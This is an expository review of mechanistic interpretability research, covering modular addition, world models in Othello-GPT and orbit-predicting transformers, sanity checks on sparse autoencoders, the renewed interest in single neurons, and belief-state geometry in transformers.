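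The exact version works on a 12-hour clock because 12 is 3 × 4. To add 5 and 9, we can first divide each by 3. The remainders are 2 and 0, so the answer must have remainder 2 when divided by 3. Dividing 5 and 9 by 4 leaves remainders 1 and 1, so the answer must also have remainder 2 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 that fits both is 2.

This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that the network uses its circles instead. Each circle arranges the numbers in a different order, and a neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on one circle. One circle only narrows down the answer, but several together leave one number clearly ahead. They proved that the number of circles needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the number at which the sums wrap round. The networks they trained followed this pattern closely.

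They also tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In most cases, the network stayed accurate when they replaced its neurons with simple waves of the kind the theory predicts. The later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. When the sums wrapped round at 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use circles that matched exact remainders.

The evidence for a common pattern in modular addition is therefore good, but its extension to other group operations is still a conjecture. For rearrangements, the conjecture relies on the account by Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues had found incomplete.

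Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of points in the same order but store their lists differently, which programmers would normally call the same algorithm. By that standard, the two explanations don't conflict. But to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, we have to know which of the two it uses. If only one circle is left, a Clock network can still work out 4 + 10 on a 12-hour clock, but a Pizza network can't.

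## How would one show that a network has learned a model of its world?

A network has a world model if it internally represents the process that generated its training data and uses that representation to produce its outputs. For example, a list of moves in a board game comes from players following rules on a board. A network that predicts the next move might represent the board, or it might only have learned which moves tend to follow others. Researchers have studied whether networks learn world models largely with games and simulated planets, because they know exactly what process produced the data.

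### Predicting moves without seeing the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs on the board, but a record of the game lists only the squares where the players placed discs, not how the colours changed.

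In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million such lists, made up of random legal moves. Each square had its own token, and nothing in the training data indicated a board. In games it had not seen, the network's top prediction was a legal move 99.99 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for an untrained network.

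There are far too many possible games to memorise. As a further check, the researchers trained the network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. It still predicted a legal move 99.98 percent of the time on sequences it had never seen. Memorising games therefore can't explain its accuracy, though it might still rely on rules of thumb. The test also doesn't show that the network can handle unfamiliar boards, because the same moves in a different order can often produce the same board.

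### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the activations encoded the state of the board by training probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, but probes made of small neural networks got only 1.7 percent wrong at the best layer. On a network with random weights, the neural-network probes got 26 percent wrong, so their accuracy on the trained network did not come simply from computing the board from the moves.

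The researchers then tested whether the network used this information. They changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then ran the rest of the network. They took as many of the network's top predictions as the edited board had legal moves, and counted each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the network's unedited predictions against the edited board.

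They also tried boards that could never occur in a legal game. With the edit, the network's predictions averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without it. The network cannot have learned from examples which moves are legal on these boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves at least partly from something like an internal board.

The edits relied on a complicated probe and many small adjustments across several layers, which weakens the evidence because they might have produced the right answer by some unusual route. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a much simpler way to make the edits. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour, which raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75 to 99.6 percent.

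The labels matter because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Combining them is a version of XOR, which no linear probe can compute. About 53 percent of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 percent of the time. The linear probes for black and white had close to that accuracy. The colours themselves are of little use to the network, because the rules are the same for both players.

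Nanda and colleagues changed who owned a disc just by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for the new owner to the activations at each layer. The network then made 0.10 errors on average, slightly fewer than with the complicated method. They could also erase a disc from the board, which led to 0.02 errors. A single addition can change the activations in far fewer ways, so it is less likely to work through an unusual route. These results therefore make it more likely that the original edits changed something the network normally uses.

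### When the network does not need the board

A small network can predict legal moves well without using the board that a probe finds in it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained a one-layer network that predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the full eight-layer network, where they were right about 91 percent of the time. But editing the board in the one-layer network did not change its predicted moves to match. This is not very surprising, since almost no computation follows the only layer. A four-layer network did respond to the edits, much like the eight-layer one.

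In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers. The probes were 99.5 percent accurate in the last two layers, but edits there had no effect, presumably because the network had already used the board state by then.

The edits also worked better early in the game. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely only on simple patterns towards the end, when there are few moves to choose from. Nanda and colleagues found some support for this. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. When the board is nearly full, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may not need to represent every disc.

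However, when Nanda and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game, the predicted moves still changed. The predictions averaged 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues edited several layers, whereas Hazineh and colleagues edited one at a time, which may explain the different results. Late in the game, the network probably uses both its representation of the board and some shortcuts.

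### Do other networks learn the same thing?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on nearly 24 million games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was about 3 to 6 percent. The original result about legal moves therefore does not depend on one design, although it is weaker for predictions further ahead.

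The researchers also looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's. They then measured how similar the transformed activations were to the other model's, on a scale where 100 percent means that they point in the same direction. The scores for seven pairs of models ranged from 69 to 97 percent.

Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided, but it seems weaker. The comparison tests whether different models represent games in similar ways, which doesn't show that they represent the board or use it. Models can have similar activations for other reasons, such as tracking how many moves have been played. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games, and the ones trained on random games still made illegal predictions between 27 and 38 percent of the time.

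### One board model or many local rules?

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to work out the board the obvious way, by replaying a game of up to 60 moves and flipping discs after each one. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer can't apply the same update repeatedly, so it would need one layer per move.

A network could instead apply many rules at once. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which concluded that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to A4, and there are discs on B4, C4 and D4, then B4 and C4 probably now belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, because the move may have trapped discs in a different direction, but enough such rules combined usually give the right answer.

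This is a serious objection to the idea that the network contains a compact program for playing Othello. But it does not conflict with the probe and edit results, which concern whether the network represents the board and uses that representation, not how it works out the board. Similarly, a probe can read a sum from Llama 3 8B's activations even though the model computes that sum through many narrow rules.

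A large set of local rules may also be simpler than it looks. A conventional program that checked all 64 squares at once would contain 64 separate checks, but one short description would cover them all. If Othello-GPT's rules have no such common pattern, we should expect it to make more mistakes in unusual positions, where rules of thumb are less reliable. Its high average accuracy can't show whether it does, because unusual positions are rare.

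### A definition of a world model

Some of these disagreements arise because people mean different things by "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test. Suppose that a world in state w produces an input x, that the network turns x into activations z, and that it then turns z into an output. The activations contain a world model if

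g(z) = φ(w)

where φ is a simplified description of the world, and g is a simple function such as a linear probe. For Othello-GPT, w is the game, x is the list of moves, φ(w) is the board, and g is the probe that reads the board from the activations. The two sides only have to be approximately equal, so a network can meet the definition while also using shortcuts.

Both functions have to be simple, because an overly powerful g, like an overly powerful probe, could calculate the board by itself. The simplicity of φ is harder to define when the world is not mathematical, and the paper suggests requiring that a person be able to understand φ.

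Under the definition, a network has a world model if it represents the current state, even if it does not simulate the effects of actions. Accuracy does not count as evidence of a world model, since a table of all possible games would be enough to predict every board in noughts and crosses.

A simple probe could still succeed for uninteresting reasons, so the paper adds further conditions. The table applies them to Othello-GPT.

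| Term | Condition | Does Othello-GPT meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No similarly simple function can get the world model directly from the input | Probably for who owns each disc, but not for which squares are empty |
| Emergent | No similarly simple function can get it from the output | Probably, since different boards can have the same legal moves |
| Causal | It determines some aspect of the output | The edits suggest so |
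| Causally complete | It determines the whole output | Probably not, given the shortcuts late in the game |

In Othello, the list of moves already shows which squares are empty, because a disc never leaves the board. A probe that finds the empty squares is therefore detecting information that was already in the data. The same problem can arise with language, because counts of which words appear near each other roughly capture some relationships, such as the one between countries and their capitals. A probe that finds these relationships inside a language model doesn't show that the model learned them by any complicated process.

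The condition about the output excludes cases where the task forces the network to represent something. A network trained to add has to produce the sum, so finding the sum just before the output is not evidence that it has learned anything beyond its task.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for local world models, which apply only to some inputs. They think these may be the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system. For example, a language model might track the objects in one kind of story without a similar world model for other kinds of text.

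### Testing how the network learns something new

Vafa and colleagues take a different approach, which does not require looking inside the network. They argue that a scientist with a good model of the world can draw sound conclusions from a few new observations, and that a network with a world model should be able to do the same. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others when it has little data. Their inductive bias probe tests whether this tendency fits a proposed world model. It is not a probe in the earlier sense, since it uses only the network's predictions. For a world with a limited number of states, it works like this:

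1. Assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each state of the world.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a small number of inputs with these labels.
3. Record the labels that the network then predicts for other inputs.
4. Repeat with many different sets of labels, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

If the network has the proposed world model, it should make the same prediction every time for two inputs that lead to the same state. It should not do so consistently for inputs that lead to different states. For addition, the state could be the sum. If we fine-tune the network to label 23 + 34 as 1, it should also label 27 + 30 as 1, because both make 57. But it should not always give 23 + 35 that label, because the sum is 58.

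The researchers tested several kinds of network trained on Othello, using 100 sets of labels with 100 examples each. The table shows the transformer's scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state. The untrained network began fine-tuning with random weights.

| Network | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
|---|---|---|
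| Untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on Othello did not make the transformer treat games that led to the same board more alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. A network that represents boards well could still produce the second result. The test used only the first ten moves of games, which tend to produce similar boards, and such a network might reasonably apply what it learned about one board to a similar one. The first result is harder to reconcile with a network that relies only on the board.

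The networks seem to have learned something closer to the list of legal moves. They were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. In the paper's words, they recovered "enough of" the board to work out which moves could come next.

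On tasks with more training data, though, learning Othello helped. A transformer first trained to predict moves judged whether there were more black or white discs with 96 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for one without that training. Vafa and colleagues say that networks with a stronger inductive bias towards the board did better on such tasks, but they report the correlations without a plus or minus sign. Recalculating two of them from the published scores gives values of the same size but negative, largely because of one untrained network. The tables therefore give weak support for using the inductive bias scores to predict how well a network will do on new tasks.

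### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment is about planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. One can also use Newton's law to answer questions unrelated to predicting the next position. The experiment tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned something like Newton's law or only something like Kepler's ellipses.

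The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

They next fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the positions. The predicted forces were poor. In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was

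F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which does not depend on the distance at all. A simple program that received the true masses and distances did much better with the same examples. Its predictions led the symbolic regression to Newton's law all five times, so the method could find the law when the predictions followed it.

An orbit does not reveal a planet's mass, so the task may seem unfair. A heavy planet and a light one follow practically the same path around a star, but the force on the heavy one is greater. The researchers therefore included two true values of the force from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough to set the scale. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do depend on both masses, but the formula was still wrong.

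The inductive bias probe gave a similar result. After being fine-tuned on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions when the states were similar.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three leading language models of 2025 a planet's positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces. The models' predictions for the other positions were mostly poor. But such models can state Newton's law when asked, so failing this kind of test shows that a network did not apply a law to a new task, not that it has no representation of the law.

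### From Kepler to Newton

In a reply, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the original training method stopped the network from learning Newton's law. They changed three things about the training, using a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun.

Liu and colleagues began with the way the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Tokens start with random codes, so the network has to learn that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined the published network, a linear probe on the learned codes accounted for only 86 percent of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a blurry cloud. The network predicts positions so accurately that it must be able to tell the intervals apart, but its codes are a poor starting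 point for calculating distance.

In a test with simple waves, halving the number of tokens reduced the unexplained variation by a factor of about 2.5, a slightly larger reduction than from doubling the amount of data. But fewer tokens also make the positions less precise, so the researchers tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Using ordinary numbers caused small errors to build up when the network predicted a whole orbit one position at a time, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues solved the problem of accumulating errors by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network's predictions less sensitive to small errors in earlier ones. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers led to better predictions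 than tokens did, regardless of the amount of training data.

But better predictions did not lead to Newton's law, which required a third change, to the number of past positions the network could use. The table shows the percentage of the variation that linear probes could account for at the best place found in each network.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and direction of the ellipse |
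|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 | About 90 |
| 100 | About 90 | 99.8 |

Given 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's path and continue it, as Kepler might have done. Two positions are too few to fit the curve directly, and a network given only two seems to take Newton's approach and calculate the force. The network given 100 positions made more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing the network with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that fits an ellipse over the one that calculates the force.

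There are reasons to be cautious about calling the second network Newtonian. For short time steps, Newton's law implies that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The force is proportional to the acceleration, so if the activations contain the two positions the network received and the one it is about to predict, a linear probe can estimate the direction and strength of the force along each axis by adding and subtracting them. The task would then almost guarantee the probe's success, which is the kind of trivial result that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg want to exclude. The probes also recovered the overall size of the force, which is better evidence because they could not get it by adding and subtracting positions.

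The simulation was also easier because the sun's pull was the same in every example. Two positions show where a planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, but not how heavy its star is. In Vafa and colleagues' simulation, the star's mass varied, so a network given only two positions could not have computed how strongly the star was pulling.

### How the results fit together

The experiments seem to conflict mainly because they test different claims. The table shows what they found for each one.

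| Claim | Othello | Orbits |
|---|---|---|
| The network predicts accurately | Yes | Yes, in both studies |
| Its activations contain the state of the world | Yes, in linear form | Force or ellipse in Liu and colleagues' networks, depending on how many positions they could use |
| It uses that information to predict | Yes, at least in networks with several layers | Not tested by editing activations |
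| It relies on the world model when learning new tasks | Only partly | No in Vafa and colleagues' network, not tested in Liu and colleagues' |

A network can use the board to predict moves and still not rely on it when learning something else. Othello-GPT's activations also contain other information, such as the most recent moves, and fine-tuning on a few examples can pick up any of it that happens to fit the labels. The edits show that the board affects the predicted moves, but not that it is the only thing the network has learned or the easiest for further training to use.

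Both orbit studies found that a network can predict planets' motion accurately without representing the force in a form it can readily use. They support different conclusions about transformers in general. Vafa and colleagues showed that one transformer with a standard training method did not acquire Newton's law. Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can represent forces when it is limited to two positions, but its designers chose that limit because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more.

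Two experiments are missing. Researchers could edit the representation of force inside the network that is given two positions and check whether the predicted orbit bends as Newton's law requires. They could also fine-tune that network on a few true forces, as in the original study, and check whether the resulting formula is now correct.

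## Can a network's representations be interpreted without a theory of what to look for?

The researchers who looked for a board inside Othello-GPT already knew the rules of Othello, so they knew what a representation of the board would have to contain. Nobody has a comparable description of the process that produces ordinary text. Language model researchers therefore often record activations first and look for patterns afterwards. An experiment on a computer chip suggests that patterns found this way can be real but reveal little about how the system works.

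In *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its logic down to its 3,510 transistors, and a simulation let the researchers record or disable any transistor. They studied the chip's behaviour while it ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

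They disabled transistors one at a time, which is a form of ablation. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. The transistors perform simple functions that aren't specific to any game, and some form circuits that add binary digits, but someone who didn't know the chip might have concluded from these results that it contained Donkey Kong transistors.

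The researchers also compared how often each transistor switched on to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors tracked the brightness closely, much as some neurons track features of an image. But the five examples they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Both the transistors' activity and the picture probably varied with the stage of the game.

Jonas and Kording note that disabling transistors might have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat one mathematical operation at every step. Researchers try something similar when they test a language model only on sums. But Li and Subramani found that even then, the components that matter most may be ones the model needs for almost everything.

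An engineered chip is different from a trained network, and the neuroscience methods were mostly ways of looking for patterns rather than testing hypotheses. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could find out by trying all eight combinations of two binary digits and a carry. But someone who had never heard of an adder would not have thought of one from the results.

### What a theory would add

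The methods in earlier sections can test a hypothesis, but someone has to supply it. A probe needs labels to predict, and an interchange intervention needs an algorithm to compare with the network. A theory could supply these by defining the parts to divide the network into. The useful parts of the chip are adders and registers (small stores of numbers), each made of many transistors. In a network, they might be neurons, directions in the activations, attention heads or pieces of the parameters.

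A theory could also predict a structure before anyone looks for it. This matters because a researcher who inspects thousands of candidates will find some that look meaningful by chance, whereas a specific prediction can turn out to be wrong. For example, mathematicians had already listed the types of matrix that could appear in the networks that combine rearrangements of objects.

Finally, a theory could explain why training produces one structure rather than another that gives the same answers. Without such an explanation, we have little reason to expect another network to have the same structure as the one we studied.

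### What is a feature?

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to look for a network's parts without labels. Researchers turned to them because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One proposed explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activations and using only a few features at a time. In symbols,

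x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is a list of n activations, each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero. The number of features, m, is much larger than n.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns x into a list of m strengths, z₁ to zₘ, none of them negative. Its decoder has a direction d for each feature, and rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

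x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where b is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer versions drop the penalty and limit how many features can be active. Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly, such as "legal terms".

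The method needs no labels, but it assumes that features are directions, that they add together, and that few are active at once. If these assumptions are slightly wrong, the autoencoder can find the wrong features. Suppose a network represents two-digit numbers using one direction for each tens digit and one for each units digit, 19 in all, at right angles. For 57, the directions for "5 tens" and "7 units" are both active with strength 1, which adds 2λ to the loss. An autoencoder with 90 features could instead give each number its own feature. The feature for 57 would point halfway between the two digit directions and have a strength of √2. If all directions have the same length, this reconstructs the activations equally well and adds only 1.41λ, so training favours it. The researcher would report a feature for 57, although the network represents the two digits separately.

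*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) describes problems of this kind in real autoencoders. Small autoencoders miss some features, while the features in larger ones turn out to have parts. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside networks, lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature, and Sharkey traces many of the field's conceptual problems to this. If we don't know whether a feature is a direction, something a person can name, or something the network uses, we can't say whether an autoencoder has found the right ones.

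### Autoencoders on random networks

If features reflect what a network has learned, an autoencoder should do much worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights, a comparison similar to the random-weight baselines for probes.

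To score a feature, the researchers had another language model read examples of text that activated it and write a description. The model then saw more examples with some words marked, and used the description to judge whether those words were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, though the gap between them was wider in the smaller models. The scores fell to near chance in a control where every word received a new random code each time it appeared, so the test can detect a complete lack of structure.

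In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random networks they mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "seven" is easy to describe, and an untrained network can have one because each word already has its own code. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual average scores don't show any additional structure autoencoders find in trained networks, not that they find none. They also mention an earlier study of chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because many of its concepts, like its rare words, appear only occasionally.

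Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers with about 20 features active at a time, and some features were much more common than others, as in real networks. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common ones, and the best recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features, even when the data fit its assumptions.

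They then compared ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, with versions in which they had restricted some parts to random values. The table shows four common measures, for each of which 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
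| Accuracy of predicting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The similarity is less damaging than it looks, because the baseline that came closest in rebuilding activations and changing facts was only partly random and could still learn a good deal. Its directions started at random but could move by up to about 37 degrees during training. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 to any given feature, where 1 means identical, but a shift of 37 degrees can raise this to about 0.6.

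When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the first score fell to 0.58 and the last to roughly 0.6, so learned directions matter for those two measures. But in one comparison of how well single features predict concepts, the version with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary autoencoder. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders in general.

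### Are single neurons the right unit after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and stopped trying to interpret individual neurons too soon. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cats and cars is detecting a V shape that both have. He attributes the network's other confusing neurons mainly to flaws in its design and to weak tools for studying it. In a better-designed network of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

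Other researchers had also begun returning to neurons. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a language model's calculations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with an autoencoder's features. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, at Anthropic) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled.

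In one of their examples, a neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if we define its job by what activates it, but only one if we define it by what the neuron contributes to the output. The finding about unrelated concepts supports the second definition, but doesn't make it the only reasonable one.

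The number of neurons involved is another problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that its sparsity figures come from one model. In that model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in selected parts of each layer raised prediction error by just 2.9 percent.

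The reply tested 23 other open models, allowing the same increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, the explanation of a single prediction might get longer as models grow.

*Media Monitor* reports mixed reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the leading models work. The microprocessor is also a reason for caution, because Jonas and Kording knew exactly what every transistor did and how it connected to the others, and their methods still did not reveal how the chip computed. Descriptions of single neurons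 would be very useful evidence, but someone would still have to work out how the neurons combine to add two numbers.

### The same picture from two different networks

Neither autoencoders nor descriptions of neurons show what structure to expect, and a network's outputs may not either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Every neuron has an activation for each pixel, so the researchers could display each neuron as a picture.

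The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The researchers then gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the first network's picture of a skull. The two pictures looked identical, and they covered every possible input, so no test of the outputs could have told the networks apart.

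The two networks were very different internally. The Picbreeder network produced symmetrical patterns from an early stage and had neurons for parts such as the eyes and mouth. The conventionally trained network had a patchwork of patterns, and symmetry appeared only in its output. Varying a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but in the other network it only distorted the picture.

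Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation. A network fractures a concept if it represents that concept in several unconnected ways, for example by using one method of addition for physics and another for calculus. It entangles concepts if changing one also changes others that should be independent.

The second network might look orderly in different coordinates, just as rotating the hidden units revealed the inputs p and q in an earlier example. The researchers tried other coordinates and also changed many weights at once in random directions, and the disorder remained. This makes a hidden order less plausible, though no one can try every possible set of coordinates.

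The comparison may also favour Picbreeder. Its users chose each picture from a set of variations, which probably rewarded networks that varied in orderly ways. The other network only had to match one picture. The researchers could recognise the disorder because anyone can see that a skull is roughly symmetrical. We have no such standard for a well-organised network for most of what a language model does.

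The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in all three attempts, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 each time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it added stationery and animals in different ways. But Llama 3.1 8B often gets a month wrong after adding correctly, so GPT-3's wrong answer about animals could also come from a step other than the addition. GPT-4's correct answers to both questions don't show that it has a single method for adding, since the second skull was also right everywhere.

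They suspect the order of learning causes the difference. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later versions could build on the symmetry. If they are right, predicting a network's structure requires knowing how it learned as well as what it outputs.

### A structure that theory predicted

In at least one case, researchers predicted the structure of a transformer's activations and then found it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on tokens generated by simple random processes with hidden states. The transformers received the tokens but never the states.

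Consider a process with two states, P and Q. In state P it prints A 80 percent of the time and otherwise B, and in state Q it prints A only 20 percent of the time. After each token, it switches state with a probability of 10 percent. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees an A should put the chance that the process was in P at 80 percent. Allowing for a possible switch, the chance that it is in P now is

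0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

By the same reasoning, the probability rises to about 84 percent after a second A and falls to about 43 percent after a B. These probabilities are the observer's belief state. They contain everything in the past tokens that helps predict future ones, so a perfect predictor has to keep track of them in some form.

For a process with two hidden states, each belief about the current state is a point on a line. With three, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one three-state process, the points that an ideal observer would reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers calculated this fractal from the process alone. They then trained a transformer to predict the next token, fitted a linear map from its activations to the triangle, and found the same fractal, which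 became clearer as training went on.

The theory also predicts that a network will distinguish between two beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. A network that represented only the next token would not need to distinguish them. In a second process with such beliefs, the transformer's activations did distinguish them, but the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see the full pattern.

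This is stronger evidence than a pattern someone notices afterwards, because the theory specified where thousands of points should go. But the linear map is still a kind of probe, so a good fit does not show that the network uses the belief. The theory also specifies what an ideal predictor must remember, but not how the layers calculate it or how they learn to do so during training.

Applying it to a language model would be much harder, because nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites the study and work on modular addition as cases where the link between the structure of the data and what the network learns is especially clear. In both cases, researchers chose data whose structure they already understood.

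### Does the field already have a paradigm?

Researchers often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has no agreed set of concepts, methods and standards. Sharkey disagrees, arguing that it inherited nearly all of these from neuroscience and earlier work on neural networks, including the idea that networks represent things and the practice of disabling a part to see what it does. If so, the lesson of the microprocessor applies quite directly to interpretability. Sharkey is dissatisfied with this inheritance because neuroscience has made limited progress in explaining how brains compute, and thinks that the problems with autoencoders have put interpretability in a crisis.

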